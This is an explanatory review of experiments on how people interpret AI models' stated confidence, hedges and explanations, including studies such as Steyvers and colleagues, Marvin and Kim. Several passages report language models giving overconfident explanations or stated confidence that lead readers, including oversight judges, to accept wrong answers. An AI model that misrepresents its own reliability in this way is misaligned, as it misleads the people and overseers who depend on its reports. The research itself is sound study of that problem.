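The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high school to professional level. GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions. The researchers used the token probability of the chosen letter on MMLU and of the word "true" on the trivia questions.

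They selected 350 questions each for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 336 trivia questions for GPT-4o mini, and tried to include equal numbers at each level of token probability. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of its questions correctly, PaLM 2 50% and GPT-4o mini 63%.

The model received its own answer in a separate prompt, with a request to explain it. One question was about what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity and explained that the carts now move as one object. Its explanation expressed no doubt, and the prompt did not request any.

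In the first experiment, 122 people recruited online in the United States each read 40 questions with the model's explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. On the multiple-choice questions, they then chose an answer themselves. Few had specialist knowledge, so most had little besides the explanation to judge by.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in calibration between model and reader the calibration gap, and the difference in sorting the discrimination gap. With the measures they used, these are

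calibration gap = ECE of the readers' estimates − ECE of the token probabilities

discrimination gap = AUC of the token probabilities − AUC of the readers' estimates

A positive gap means that the readers did worse than the model's token probabilities.

| Ordinary explanations | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, token probabilities | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
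| Calibration gap | 0.160 | 0.137 | 0.024 |
| AUC, token probabilities | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, readers | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Discrimination gap | 0.162 | 0.144 | 0.188 |

Readers told right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.6 for all three models. GPT-4o mini had almost no calibration gap but the largest discrimination gap.

On the multiple-choice questions, readers erred mostly by being overconfident. The choice of questions may explain some of this. GPT-3.5 was right on 63% of the whole MMLU test, and GPT-4o mini on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, so readers who expected the same accuracy on the harder selected questions would have overestimated both models. This can't explain the result for PaLM 2, whose readers had the highest ECE of all, because its accuracy was 51% on the whole test and 50% on the selected questions.

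Readers who thought they knew a topic did no better. With GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.600 for those who rated their own expertise above 50% and 0.579 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why explanations sound more confident than the token probabilities warrant. One is that developers train chat models on people's preferences between replies, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The other is that a model that has already given an answer produces the text most consistent with it. The second reason fits the experiment, where the model had to explain an answer it had already given, but the researchers tested neither.

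### Matching the wording to the token probability

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the confidence and length of the models' explanations. They told the models to explain why they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of their answers, and to begin with "I am". Long explanations had no length limit, short ones used as few words as possible, and the briefest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." This made nine versions for every question. Another 179 people took part, and each saw any given question in only one version.

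The wording had a strong effect. For all three models, readers gave lower probabilities after "not sure" than after "somewhat sure", and lower after "somewhat sure" than after "sure". The Bayes factor was above 100 for each comparison. It compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and anything above 10 counts as strong evidence of an effect.

At this stage the wording had no connection with the token probabilities. A participant was as likely to read "I am not sure" about an answer to which the model assigned 95% as about one to which it assigned 40%. A news item from UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, describes the wording as linked to the model's internal confidence, but the researchers made that link afterwards, in the analysis. For an answer with token probability p, they applied the rule

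- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂

and discarded every estimate from a reader who had seen a different wording. For GPT-3.5 the cut-offs θ₁ and θ₂ were 0.65 and 0.75. The estimates that remained simulate a model whose wording follows its token probabilities.

| Matched wording | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, readers | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
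| Calibration gap | 0.046 | 0.071 | −0.030 |
| AUC, readers | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| Discrimination gap | 0.057 | 0.094 | 0.092 |
| Share of the original discrimination gap that remained | 35% | 65% | 49% |

Both gaps narrowed for every model. GPT-4o mini's readers were better calibrated than its token probabilities, which were somewhat too low on the trivia questions. The gap in telling right answers from wrong ones closed less fully. Part of what remains is unavoidable with only three phrases, because GPT-3.5's answers at 30% and at 60% confidence both get "not sure" and a reader can't tell which is more likely to be right. Readers also respond to other features of the text, such as its length.

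The true improvement may be smaller or larger than reported. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best combination of ECE and AUC on the same estimates they then reported, which inflates the improvement. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the ECE 0.203, both still better than with ordinary explanations. But the hedges participants read were often unwarranted, and people who knew that a model's "not sure" was reliable might give it more weight.

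A model told to explain why it is unsure may produce bad arguments as well as hedges. In the cart example, the short "not sure" version ends by giving D, linear momentum, as the correct answer, although A is right and the model had chosen it. Some of the drop in readers' confidence could therefore come from the bad argument rather than the hedging. A further experiment with 81 people reduces this worry. The models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and in the published example the reasons stayed nearly the same. When the explanations were matched in the same way, readers reached an AUC of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2.

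Better sorting did not lead to better answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording did not improve their accuracy, which is what Li and Steyvers's account of the ideal judge would predict for readers who have no better answer to substitute for a doubtful one.

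The largest limit is that the experimenters chose the wording based on the token probabilities. The results show how much readers could gain if a model's words followed those probabilities, but not whether any model's words do so unprompted. In the small models that Miao and Ungar examined, stated confidence had little to do with the model's internal estimate of success, so hedges based on it would help readers less.

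### Longer explanations

The second experiment also tested the effect of length on its own. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the versions without reasons had about nine. The answer was the same in each case, so the extra words could not make it more likely to be right.

Readers were more confident after a long explanation than after a short one (a Bayes factor of 25), and more confident after a short one than when no reasons were given (above 100). But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 moderately favours no difference. Both AUCs are close to chance partly because the wording in this comparison was unrelated to the token probabilities.

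Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations shallowly and took length as a sign of quality. The length of a long explanation can therefore counteract a hedge at its start. A developer who makes a model's explanations more thorough may raise readers' confidence in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

More recent models also write out their reasoning at length, and some products show it to users. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school and knew enough science to follow an explanation, but rarely enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

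People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and about 53% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the model's full reasoning accepted 76% and 55%, and those who saw an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer accepted 75% and 58%. A fourth group read arguments both for and against the answer and accepted 68% and 47%. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this weakly, since the group that read the full reasoning judged the same share of answers correctly as the two-sided group (60.4%). With 25 people in each group, the difference between accepting 53% and 47% of wrong answers is also smaller than its standard error of about seven points. There is firmer evidence that one-sided explanations raise acceptance of right answers, but nothing in the study suggests that they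 help people catch wrong ones.

### What a model's answer does to people's own confidence

A model can change a reader's confidence without explaining anything. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1 and two small Llama models 10,000 yes-or-no questions. They generated the questions by combining facts from Wikidata, a public database, according to rules of inference, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each model gave an answer and the probability that it was correct. Average stated confidence was between 86% and 95%, while accuracy ranged from 35% for GPT-3.5 to 73% for o1. People who answered 2,000 of the same questions were right 66% of the time and stated 70% confidence.

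For the experiment on model input, new participants answered ten of these questions, gave the probability that each answer was right, and were paid by a proper scoring rule. They could then revise both the answers and the probabilities. A control group revised without any new information. A second group first saw the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, chosen at random for each question, and a third group saw that answer with the model's stated confidence. No group saw an explanation. The analysis covers 1,161 of the 1,364 people who finished. Sun and colleagues left out those who reported confidence below 50% on at least half the questions. Confidence that low makes little sense when there are only two options.

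| Before → after revision | Control | Model's answer | Answer and stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.8% → 65.2% | 63.0% → 69.0% | 62.4% → 69.9% |
| Average confidence in own answer | 68.1% → 69.2% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 68.5% → 84.5% |
| Overconfidence, in points | 3.3 → 4.0 | 3.7 → 8.7 | 6.1 → 14.6 |

People who saw only the answer were 5.6 points more accurate and 4.2 points more overconfident than the control group. Those who also saw the stated confidence were 7.1 points more accurate and 7.6 points more overconfident than the control group. The difference in accuracy between the two groups that saw the answer may be chance (p = 0.21), but the difference in overconfidence probably is not (p = 0.011). On average, seeing the stated confidence made people surer of their answers without clearly making them more accurate.

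The percentage did contain useful information. Models were right nearly four times in five when they stated more than 90% confidence, but about half the time when they stated 90% or less. The models in this experiment resemble the invented Model C, for which a stated 90% is a reason to doubt the answer.

When the model's confidence was between 80% and 90%, seeing its answer did not make people more accurate, but overconfidence rose by 13 points among those who saw only the answer and by 16 among those who also saw the percentage. When the confidence was above 90%, accuracy rose by 10 points in the first group and 12.5 in the second, while overconfidence hardly changed in the first and rose by 4 points in the second. The experiment can't show whether an accurate percentage would have helped, because it didn't vary how accurate the percentage was.

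The effects were concentrated among people who were initially unsure. For those whose initial confidence was below the median, seeing the answer with its percentage raised accuracy by 12 points and overconfidence by 14. Those above the median changed little on either measure. The models and the people were mostly unsure about different questions (the correlation between their confidence levels was only 0.08). This helped because an unsure person usually got an answer of average quality. When both were unsure, accuracy did not improve, and overconfidence rose by about 19 points with the answer alone and 23 with the percentage.

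How much this matters depends on what people do with their confidence. If only the number of right answers counts, the model's input helped. Sun and colleagues use a formal model to show that this benefit can become a loss when people also decide how much to invest in an answer. The payoffs used earlier for the invented models give a rough illustration. Acting on a right answer gains one point and acting on a wrong one loses three, so acting is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Before revision, a person with the last group's average confidence, 68.5%, would not have acted and would have lost nothing. After revision, at 84.5%, the same person would act and expect to gain 0.38 points per question, but at the group's actual accuracy of 69.9% would lose an average of 0.20.

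## Readers given accurate and inaccurate confidence

Sun and colleagues used whatever percentages the models stated. Researchers who write the confidence statements themselves can attach confident wording to right answers in some cases and wrong answers in others, to test whether accurate statements help more. Two experiments did this, one with a trivia game and one with logic puzzles. The trivia players learned after each round whether they had decided well, but the puzzle solvers apparently did not, so their situation was closer to that of a judge who never finds out the truth.

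### The Marvin game

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had people play a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. Every question asked for the capital of a country. The researchers chose the capitals that visitors to a trivia website found hardest, so that players would have little to go on except Marvin's wording. A player could rely on Marvin's answer or say that he would look it up later, and scored as follows:

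| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on Marvin | +1 | −1 |
| Look it up | 0 | 0 |

If Marvin has chance q of being right, relying on him earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average, which is better than looking the answer up whenever q is above one half. Marvin was right half the time, so a player who always relied on him would finish with about zero points, the same as one who always looked the answer up. The points did not affect anyone's pay, and the players knew this.

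Marvin used phrases that GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models had often produced in 2023. Some were emphatic ("I'm certain it's"), some were hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe it's"), and some were plain ("The answer is").

Before adding points and feedback, the researchers measured how people read these phrases. They showed 25 people 106 questions with only the opening words of Marvin's reply, not the answer. People relied on 89% of the emphatic openings, 86% of the plain ones and just under 10% of the hedges, so they treated plain statements as confident ones. This makes occasional hedging risky, because readers will assume the model is sure of every wrong answer it doesn't hedge.

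In the game, each player had 50 rounds and learned after each one whether their decision was right. Zhou and colleagues recruited 25 new people for each of three versions. In the calibrated version, Marvin was emphatic whenever he was right and hedged whenever he was wrong. This is a much stricter condition than calibration as defined earlier, because the wording perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. Players made the correct decision 97% of the time. They relied on 94% of emphatic answers and 7% of hedged ones in the early rounds, and on 99% and 1% after about 20 rounds.

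These players read the phrases almost correctly from the start, so they had little left to learn from feedback. Over 20 rounds, they mainly learned that this agent's wording had no exceptions. The 97% is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who were not playing seriously.

In the overconfident version, five wrong answers among the first 20 came with emphatic phrases, so only 66% of the emphatic answers in those rounds were right. Players relied on 81% of all emphatic answers and 73% of the wrong ones, and made the correct decision 76% of the time. That was about the best they could do from the wording alone, since relying on every emphatic answer and looking up every hedged one would have been correct in about 15 of the 20 rounds. The payoffs favour relying on an answer that has a two-thirds chance of being right.

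The last 30 rounds were calibrated again, but players made the correct decision only 86% of the time, while players of the calibrated version were almost perfect by that stage. They also relied on 9% of hedged answers, although these were always wrong. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 3% in the control setting, but 3% fits the calibrated game better, since people without feedback relied on nearly 10% of hedges. The five errors may therefore have kept players from learning how reliable hedges were, without making them worse at reading hedges than newcomers. If the 9% also held in the last 30 rounds, most of the remaining mistakes came from looking up emphatic answers that were right, so the lasting effect of overconfidence was mostly to make players too cautious.

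In the underconfident version, the model hedged five right answers among the first 20. Players made the correct decision only 66% of the time during this stretch, but 98% of the time afterwards. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people recover more easily from a model's underconfidence than from its overconfidence. The groups were small and the questions were all of one kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

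An earlier experiment with numerical confidence offers some support. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) found that five miscalibrated examples were enough to change how much people later trusted a system. Miscalibration on one type of question also lowered trust on other types, even though a system that is unreliable on one subject can be reliable on another.

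### The same words from another speaker or in another language

The meaning of a phrase depends on who uses it. In *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a similar game with two agents that shared a set of moderate phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's". Otherwise, one agent used only emphatic phrases and the other used only hedges. People relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time when the confident agent used them and 57% when the hesitant one did. The participants never saw the agents' answers, so they must have been responding to how each agent usually talked.

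This habit would help with the invented Model C, which states 99% for its better answers and 90% for its worse ones, because a reader who noticed that 90% was its lowest figure might treat it as a warning. But a shift of five points is far too small to correct such a scale, and readers make it whether or not the agent deserves it. More people also wanted to play another round with the confident agent (74%) than with the hesitant one (40%), which gives developers a reason to avoid hedges even when they are accurate.

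The meaning of a phrase also changes between languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language, again with only the opening words of a reply. The researchers separately measured how often models were wrong when they used emphatic wording on exam questions. They multiplied the two figures to get what they call overreliance risk:

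risk = P(reader relies | emphatic wording) × P(answer is wrong | emphatic wording)

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers rely on emphatic wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o is wrong when emphatic | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in the other languages, but this may not protect Japanese readers. The same bilingual people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, probably because Japanese speakers hedge so routinely that a hedge signals less doubt. A developer who tuned a model's hedges on English readers would overestimate their effect in Japanese.

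The risk figures are rough because the reliance rates come from geography trivia and the error rates from exam questions, and because the formula leaves out how often a model is emphatic. The English rate of 66% is also well below the 89% from the Marvin experiment, although the task was similar and the questions were equally obscure. The experiments used different phrases and different participants, and it is unclear which difference explains the gap.

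### Logic puzzles with fitting and misleading labels

People in the Marvin experiments had no answer of their own, but *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) asked 184 people to try to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers, before they saw any advice. They were then shown an answer from a supposed AI system, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could revise their own. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right for 10 of the 20 puzzles. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% without help.

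Everyone saw the same 20 puzzles in the same order, and the confidence labels varied from puzzle to puzzle, not between groups of participants. Fregosi and colleagues call a label calibrated if it shows high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels. Seven had labels that were either overconfident (high confidence for wrong advice) or underconfident (low confidence for right advice), and the other five had the moderate label.

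People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers when the label fitted the advice (95% confidence interval 18 to 23), and by 2 points when the label was misleading (about 0 to 4).

The two kinds of misleading label did harm in different ways. Low confidence in right advice led people to keep their own wrong answers, and high confidence in wrong advice led them to abandon their own right ones. Fregosi and colleagues measure both with odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that the harmful choice was the more common one:

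| | High-confidence label | Low-confidence label |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, own answer wrong: keeping the wrong answer rather than switching | 0.53 | 5.96 |
| Wrong advice, own answer right: switching to the wrong answer rather than keeping one's own | 0.46 | 0.14 |

Underconfidence had the larger effect. Most people who needed the right advice accepted it, but most rejected it when it was labeled low-confidence. Overconfidence roughly tripled the ratio for wrong advice, but even then most people who had the right answer kept it. Overconfidence also had fewer chances to do harm, because most first answers to puzzles this hard were probably wrong. Neither of these limits on the harm would apply to a judge with no answer of their own.

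The 20-point gain does not show that people could tell which labels to trust. Only eight of the 15 high or low labels matched whether the advice was correct, so over the whole session the labels were hardly better than chance. The result would be expected if people gave more weight to advice labelled high-confidence, gaining when the label was right and losing much of that gain when it was wrong.

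Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed the mismatches, because they rated the advice as slightly more useful when the label fitted (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). People may also recognise the solution to a puzzle when they see it, which would raise their rating of right advice whatever its label. The fitting and misleading labels were used with different puzzles, and the researchers acknowledge that differences in difficulty could have affected the comparison.

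### What feedback can teach

The procedure that Fregosi and colleagues describe includes no feedback, so their participants had no obvious way to discover that the labels were unreliable. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested how much people learn when they get feedback. They showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI assistant's answer about which colour was the most frequent, with its confidence. People judged whether the assistant was right and immediately found out. The colours were in fact equally frequent and the assistant was "right" half the time, so its confidence was the only useful information people had.

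Each person used one of four assistants for 50 trials. The stated confidence of all four separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, and an ideal judge who knew the scale would have judged correctly 97% of the time.

| Assistant | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct verdicts, trials 1–10 | Correct verdicts, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
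| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

After 50 trials, people did as well with the overconfident and underconfident assistants as with the standard one. The reversed scale was much harder, with 44% of people still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

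Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. A person who sees confidence c believes that the assistant is right with probability v, where

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the assistant, and w is how strongly the person responds to its confidence. With b = 0 and w = 1, the person takes the percentage at face value. After each trial, the person compares the belief v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both quantities:

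b changes by α · (g − v)

w changes by α · (g − v) · log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rate α sets the step size. In the full model, α differs between people, between b and w, and between right and wrong answers.

Suppose a person takes the scale at face value, α is always 0.1, and the assistant states 90%. If the answer is wrong, the person's belief the next time the assistant states 90% falls to about 84%. If it is right, the belief rises only to 90.5%. It takes many confident right answers to undo one confident error, which may partly explain why Marvin's five errors had such a lasting effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same rule with a single learning rate would make the effect of a hedged answer that was unexpectedly right last just as long, and Marvin's players recovered quickly from those answers.

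The rule also shows why feedback is necessary. Without the outcome g, there is nothing to compare the belief with, so neither b nor w can change in this way.

For feedback to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, the assistant's stated confidence must also differ between them. The overconfident assistant, like Model C, still stated lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so people only had to move their cut-off from 50% to 75%. Marvin used the same kind of phrases for his overconfident errors as for his right answers, so no cut-off could separate them, and players could learn only to trust all emphatic phrases less.

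Feedback on a few examples may not be enough to correct even a simple bias. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two experiments with 126 people each. Participants guessed which of three American cities a photo showed, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could then revise their guess. The assistant was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Everyone did ten practice photos and then 30 more. In the first experiment, participants got no feedback on any of the photos. In the second, the researchers told them before the practice whether the assistant was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on every practice photo but not on the other 30.

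| | No help | Explanation and practice feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the overconfident assistant as such | 26% | 74% |
| Recognised the underconfident assistant as such | 29% | 76% |
| Gain in accuracy, overconfident assistant | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |
| Gain in accuracy, underconfident assistant | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Gain in accuracy, calibrated assistant | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |

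The explanation and feedback made people far better at recognising miscalibration but hardly changed how much the assistant helped them. People with the overconfident assistant followed its wrong advice less often but also rejected more of its right advice. As well as subtracting ten points from its confidence, they lost trust in its answers, which were as accurate as in the other groups.

This is weaker evidence against feedback than it may appear. People had only ten examples, compared with fifty in Li and Steyvers's experiment. Li and colleagues also let each confidence score vary around its average, but they don't say that the scores were higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If they weren't, knowing about the bias couldn't have helped anyone decide which answers to accept. People also received the explanation and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

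### Judges who get no feedback

Some of these results should still apply to people who judge a model's answers for oversight, who often get no feedback. People heeded emphatic phrases and discounted hedges before they had any feedback. They also treated plain statements as confident ones and read the same words differently in different languages. In the study by Fregosi and colleagues, people solving puzzles followed high-confidence labels even though many were misleading.

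People needed feedback both to play almost perfectly in the later rounds with Marvin and to use an overconfident scale successfully. The lasting loss of trust after Marvin's confident errors also depended on feedback, because players had to learn of the errors before they could lose trust. A judge without feedback doesn't become too cautious in this way but keeps accepting confident errors. In the version of the photo experiment without feedback, people trusted the overconfident assistant about as much as the calibrated one, and only about a quarter noticed the problem.

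An organisation could give its judges practice on questions with known answers before they turn to the real ones. This would work only if the model's confidence means the same thing on both sets, and it may not. The models that Michael and colleagues tested were underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. Questions with known answers are likely to be easier, so practice on them could teach judges to trust a model too much on the hard ones.

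## Uncertainty shown in medical answers

Readers who doubt a model's answer can reject it or check it. People in the Marvin and logic puzzle experiments could not check answers, but two experiments with medical questions let people follow links and search the web before deciding. The medical experiments therefore show both whether signs of uncertainty lead readers to check an answer and whether readers believe it.

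### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer and a quick search would not settle. Three of the four groups saw replies presented as coming from "AI system A", a fictional search engine. The replies came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and included links to sources. The researchers chose the questions so that four of the eight replies were wrong.

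One group saw the replies without hedges. A second group saw half of the replies open with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". A third group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", on half of the replies. The fourth group had no AI. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

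| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Over-reliance: same answer when the AI was wrong | 67.0% | 52.2% | 59.9% | 35.3% |
| Under-reliance: different answer when the AI was right | 11.5% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 22.1% |
| Searched the internet (own report) | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |

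The group without AI never saw the replies, so its figures show how often people reach the same answers by themselves. All the percentages are estimates from statistical models.

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI (p < 0.05) and raised their accuracy (p < 0.01). They also lowered people's confidence in the AI's answers from 3.95 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges changed all three measures in the same directions, but not significantly. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results are only weak evidence that first-person wording works better.

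Readers' willingness to use and depend on the system averaged 2.91 out of five with first-person hedges, 3.36 with impersonal ones and 3.25 with none. First-person hedges may therefore make readers more accurate but less inclined to use the system again.

The gain in accuracy came from the questions the AI got wrong. With first-person hedges, over-reliance fell by about 15 points and under-reliance hardly changed. This breakdown was not part of the registered analysis plan, so it is less certain than the overall result.

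The hedges were placed at random, so readers couldn't use them to identify wrong answers. The most likely explanation for the gain is that the hedges prompted people to check. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 23% of the unhedged answers and 34% of the hedged ones, a significant difference. A search will often show whether an answer is right, which would explain why people rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. However, the groups with hedges did not search significantly more overall than the group without them, so the evidence for this explanation is incomplete.

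The people without AI were significantly more accurate than those who saw unhedged replies. Kim and colleagues did not test whether they were also more accurate than those who saw hedged replies. The AI was wrong half the time, and a more accurate one could easily reverse the result.

### The effect of where the hedges fall

Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group. Because they included both right and wrong answers with and without hedges, their results give a rough idea of what would happen if a model hedged its wrong answers or, less helpfully, its right ones.

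| Correct answers from participants | First-person: no hedge | First-person: hedge | Impersonal: no hedge | Impersonal: hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 92% | 89% | 95% | 83% |
| AI was wrong | 44% | 52% | 33% | 48% |

Suppose half the answers are wrong and the model hedges only those. Readers would be correct about 72% of the time with first-person hedges (the average of 92% and 52%) and about 71% with impersonal ones. If the model hedged only its right answers, the figures would be 66% and 58%. Hedging the wrong answers instead of the right ones would therefore raise readers' accuracy by about 6 points with first-person hedges and 13 with impersonal ones.

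First-person hedges seem to have made people more careful about every answer. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants in that group got 44% of questions right, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. The impersonal group also got 33%, so it was more cautious only about answers with hedges. General caution helps when hedges are random, but to tell right answers from wrong ones, a judge needs each hedge to affect only its own answer. On these figures, the impersonal wording did that better, though its overall effect was weaker.

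These estimates rest on four right and four wrong answers per person, and the standard errors are large. They also come from people who had no reason to think the hedges were accurate. Readers who had learned from feedback that a system's hedges were reliable, as Marvin's players did, would probably give them more weight. Without such feedback, even perfectly placed hedges would have brought people only to about the level of the group without AI, which averages 71% by the same calculation.

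### Whole answers, relations between claims, and single words

A hedge at the start of a reply applies to the whole of it, although some of its claims may be much less certain than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 people with no medical occupation eight yes-or-no medical questions and replies from GPT-4o mini, four of them wrong. Each group of 48 saw the same replies with a different display:

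- The baseline group saw no uncertainty.
- The whole-answer group saw one percentage under the reply, such as "Uncertainty: 55.0%", which the model had stated itself.
- The relation-level group saw a diagram that split the reply into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. These also came from the model's statements, after an adjustment.
- The word-level group saw uncertain words shaded red, darker for more uncertainty.

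The word-level display is the only one based on token probabilities instead of stated confidence. For a word made of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the researchers calculated

uncertainty = 1 − exp((1/n) · Σ log pᵢ)

A word made of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets an uncertainty of 0.4.

| | Baseline | Whole answer | Relations | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
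| Same answer as the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Same answer when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Same answer when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the baseline. The researchers tested for significance in every row except the two that split agreement by whether the AI was right.

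None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy. Word-level marks raised agreement with the AI by about six points whether its answer was right or wrong, so people were no better at detecting errors. This rise may be due to chance, since it was barely significant and the researchers tested many outcomes.

Word-level marks are unlikely to help much, because token probabilities apply to wording rather than to claims. A word can turn red because the model could easily have used a synonym, and a false claim in predictable wording stays unmarked. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks reassure readers locally. Readers may well have taken the unmarked words as confirmed, much as people treated Marvin's plain statements as confident ones.

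The whole-answer result is more puzzling, because the percentages in that display were informative. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, and three of the four right answers had 52%, 21% and 7%. If each of these right answers is paired with each wrong one, the right answer has the lower uncertainty in 11 of the 12 pairs, an AUC of 0.92. Even if the fourth right answer had the highest uncertainty, the AUC would be 0.69. On a yes-or-no question, an uncertainty above 50% means that the opposite answer is more likely. A reader who followed that rule would have been correct on five of these seven questions, or 71%. The people who saw the percentages were correct on 62% of all eight questions.

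Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that accuracy didn't improve because models' uncertainty estimates are often overconfident and because the questions were hard. Overconfidence doesn't fit the whole-answer display, where three of the four wrong answers had uncertainties above 50%. Some readers may have misread the scale, since a high percentage meant doubt here and people are more used to percentages that show confidence. Others may have ignored the figure because they didn't know where it came from, which several participants complained about. The experiment didn't test either possibility, and eight questions are too few to show how well GPT-4o mini's percentages separate its right answers from its wrong ones in general.

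The whole-answer and relation-level displays lowered people's confidence in their own answers. Some reduction was probably justified, because people rated their confidence above 4 out of 5 when they were right about two-thirds of the time. But it didn't help them choose the right answer. The percentages that Sun and colleagues showed raised people's confidence, probably because the models in that study stated very high confidence on average.

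### Warnings that apply to every answer

Chatbot companies usually put one fixed warning below the conversation, such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fuller warning works better for health information. Of the 500 participants, 116 saw only the short disclaimer. The other 384 first read a series of cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad reply to a health question. Some cards described general risks and others described risks specific to health. Some participants also read how the models produce text. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

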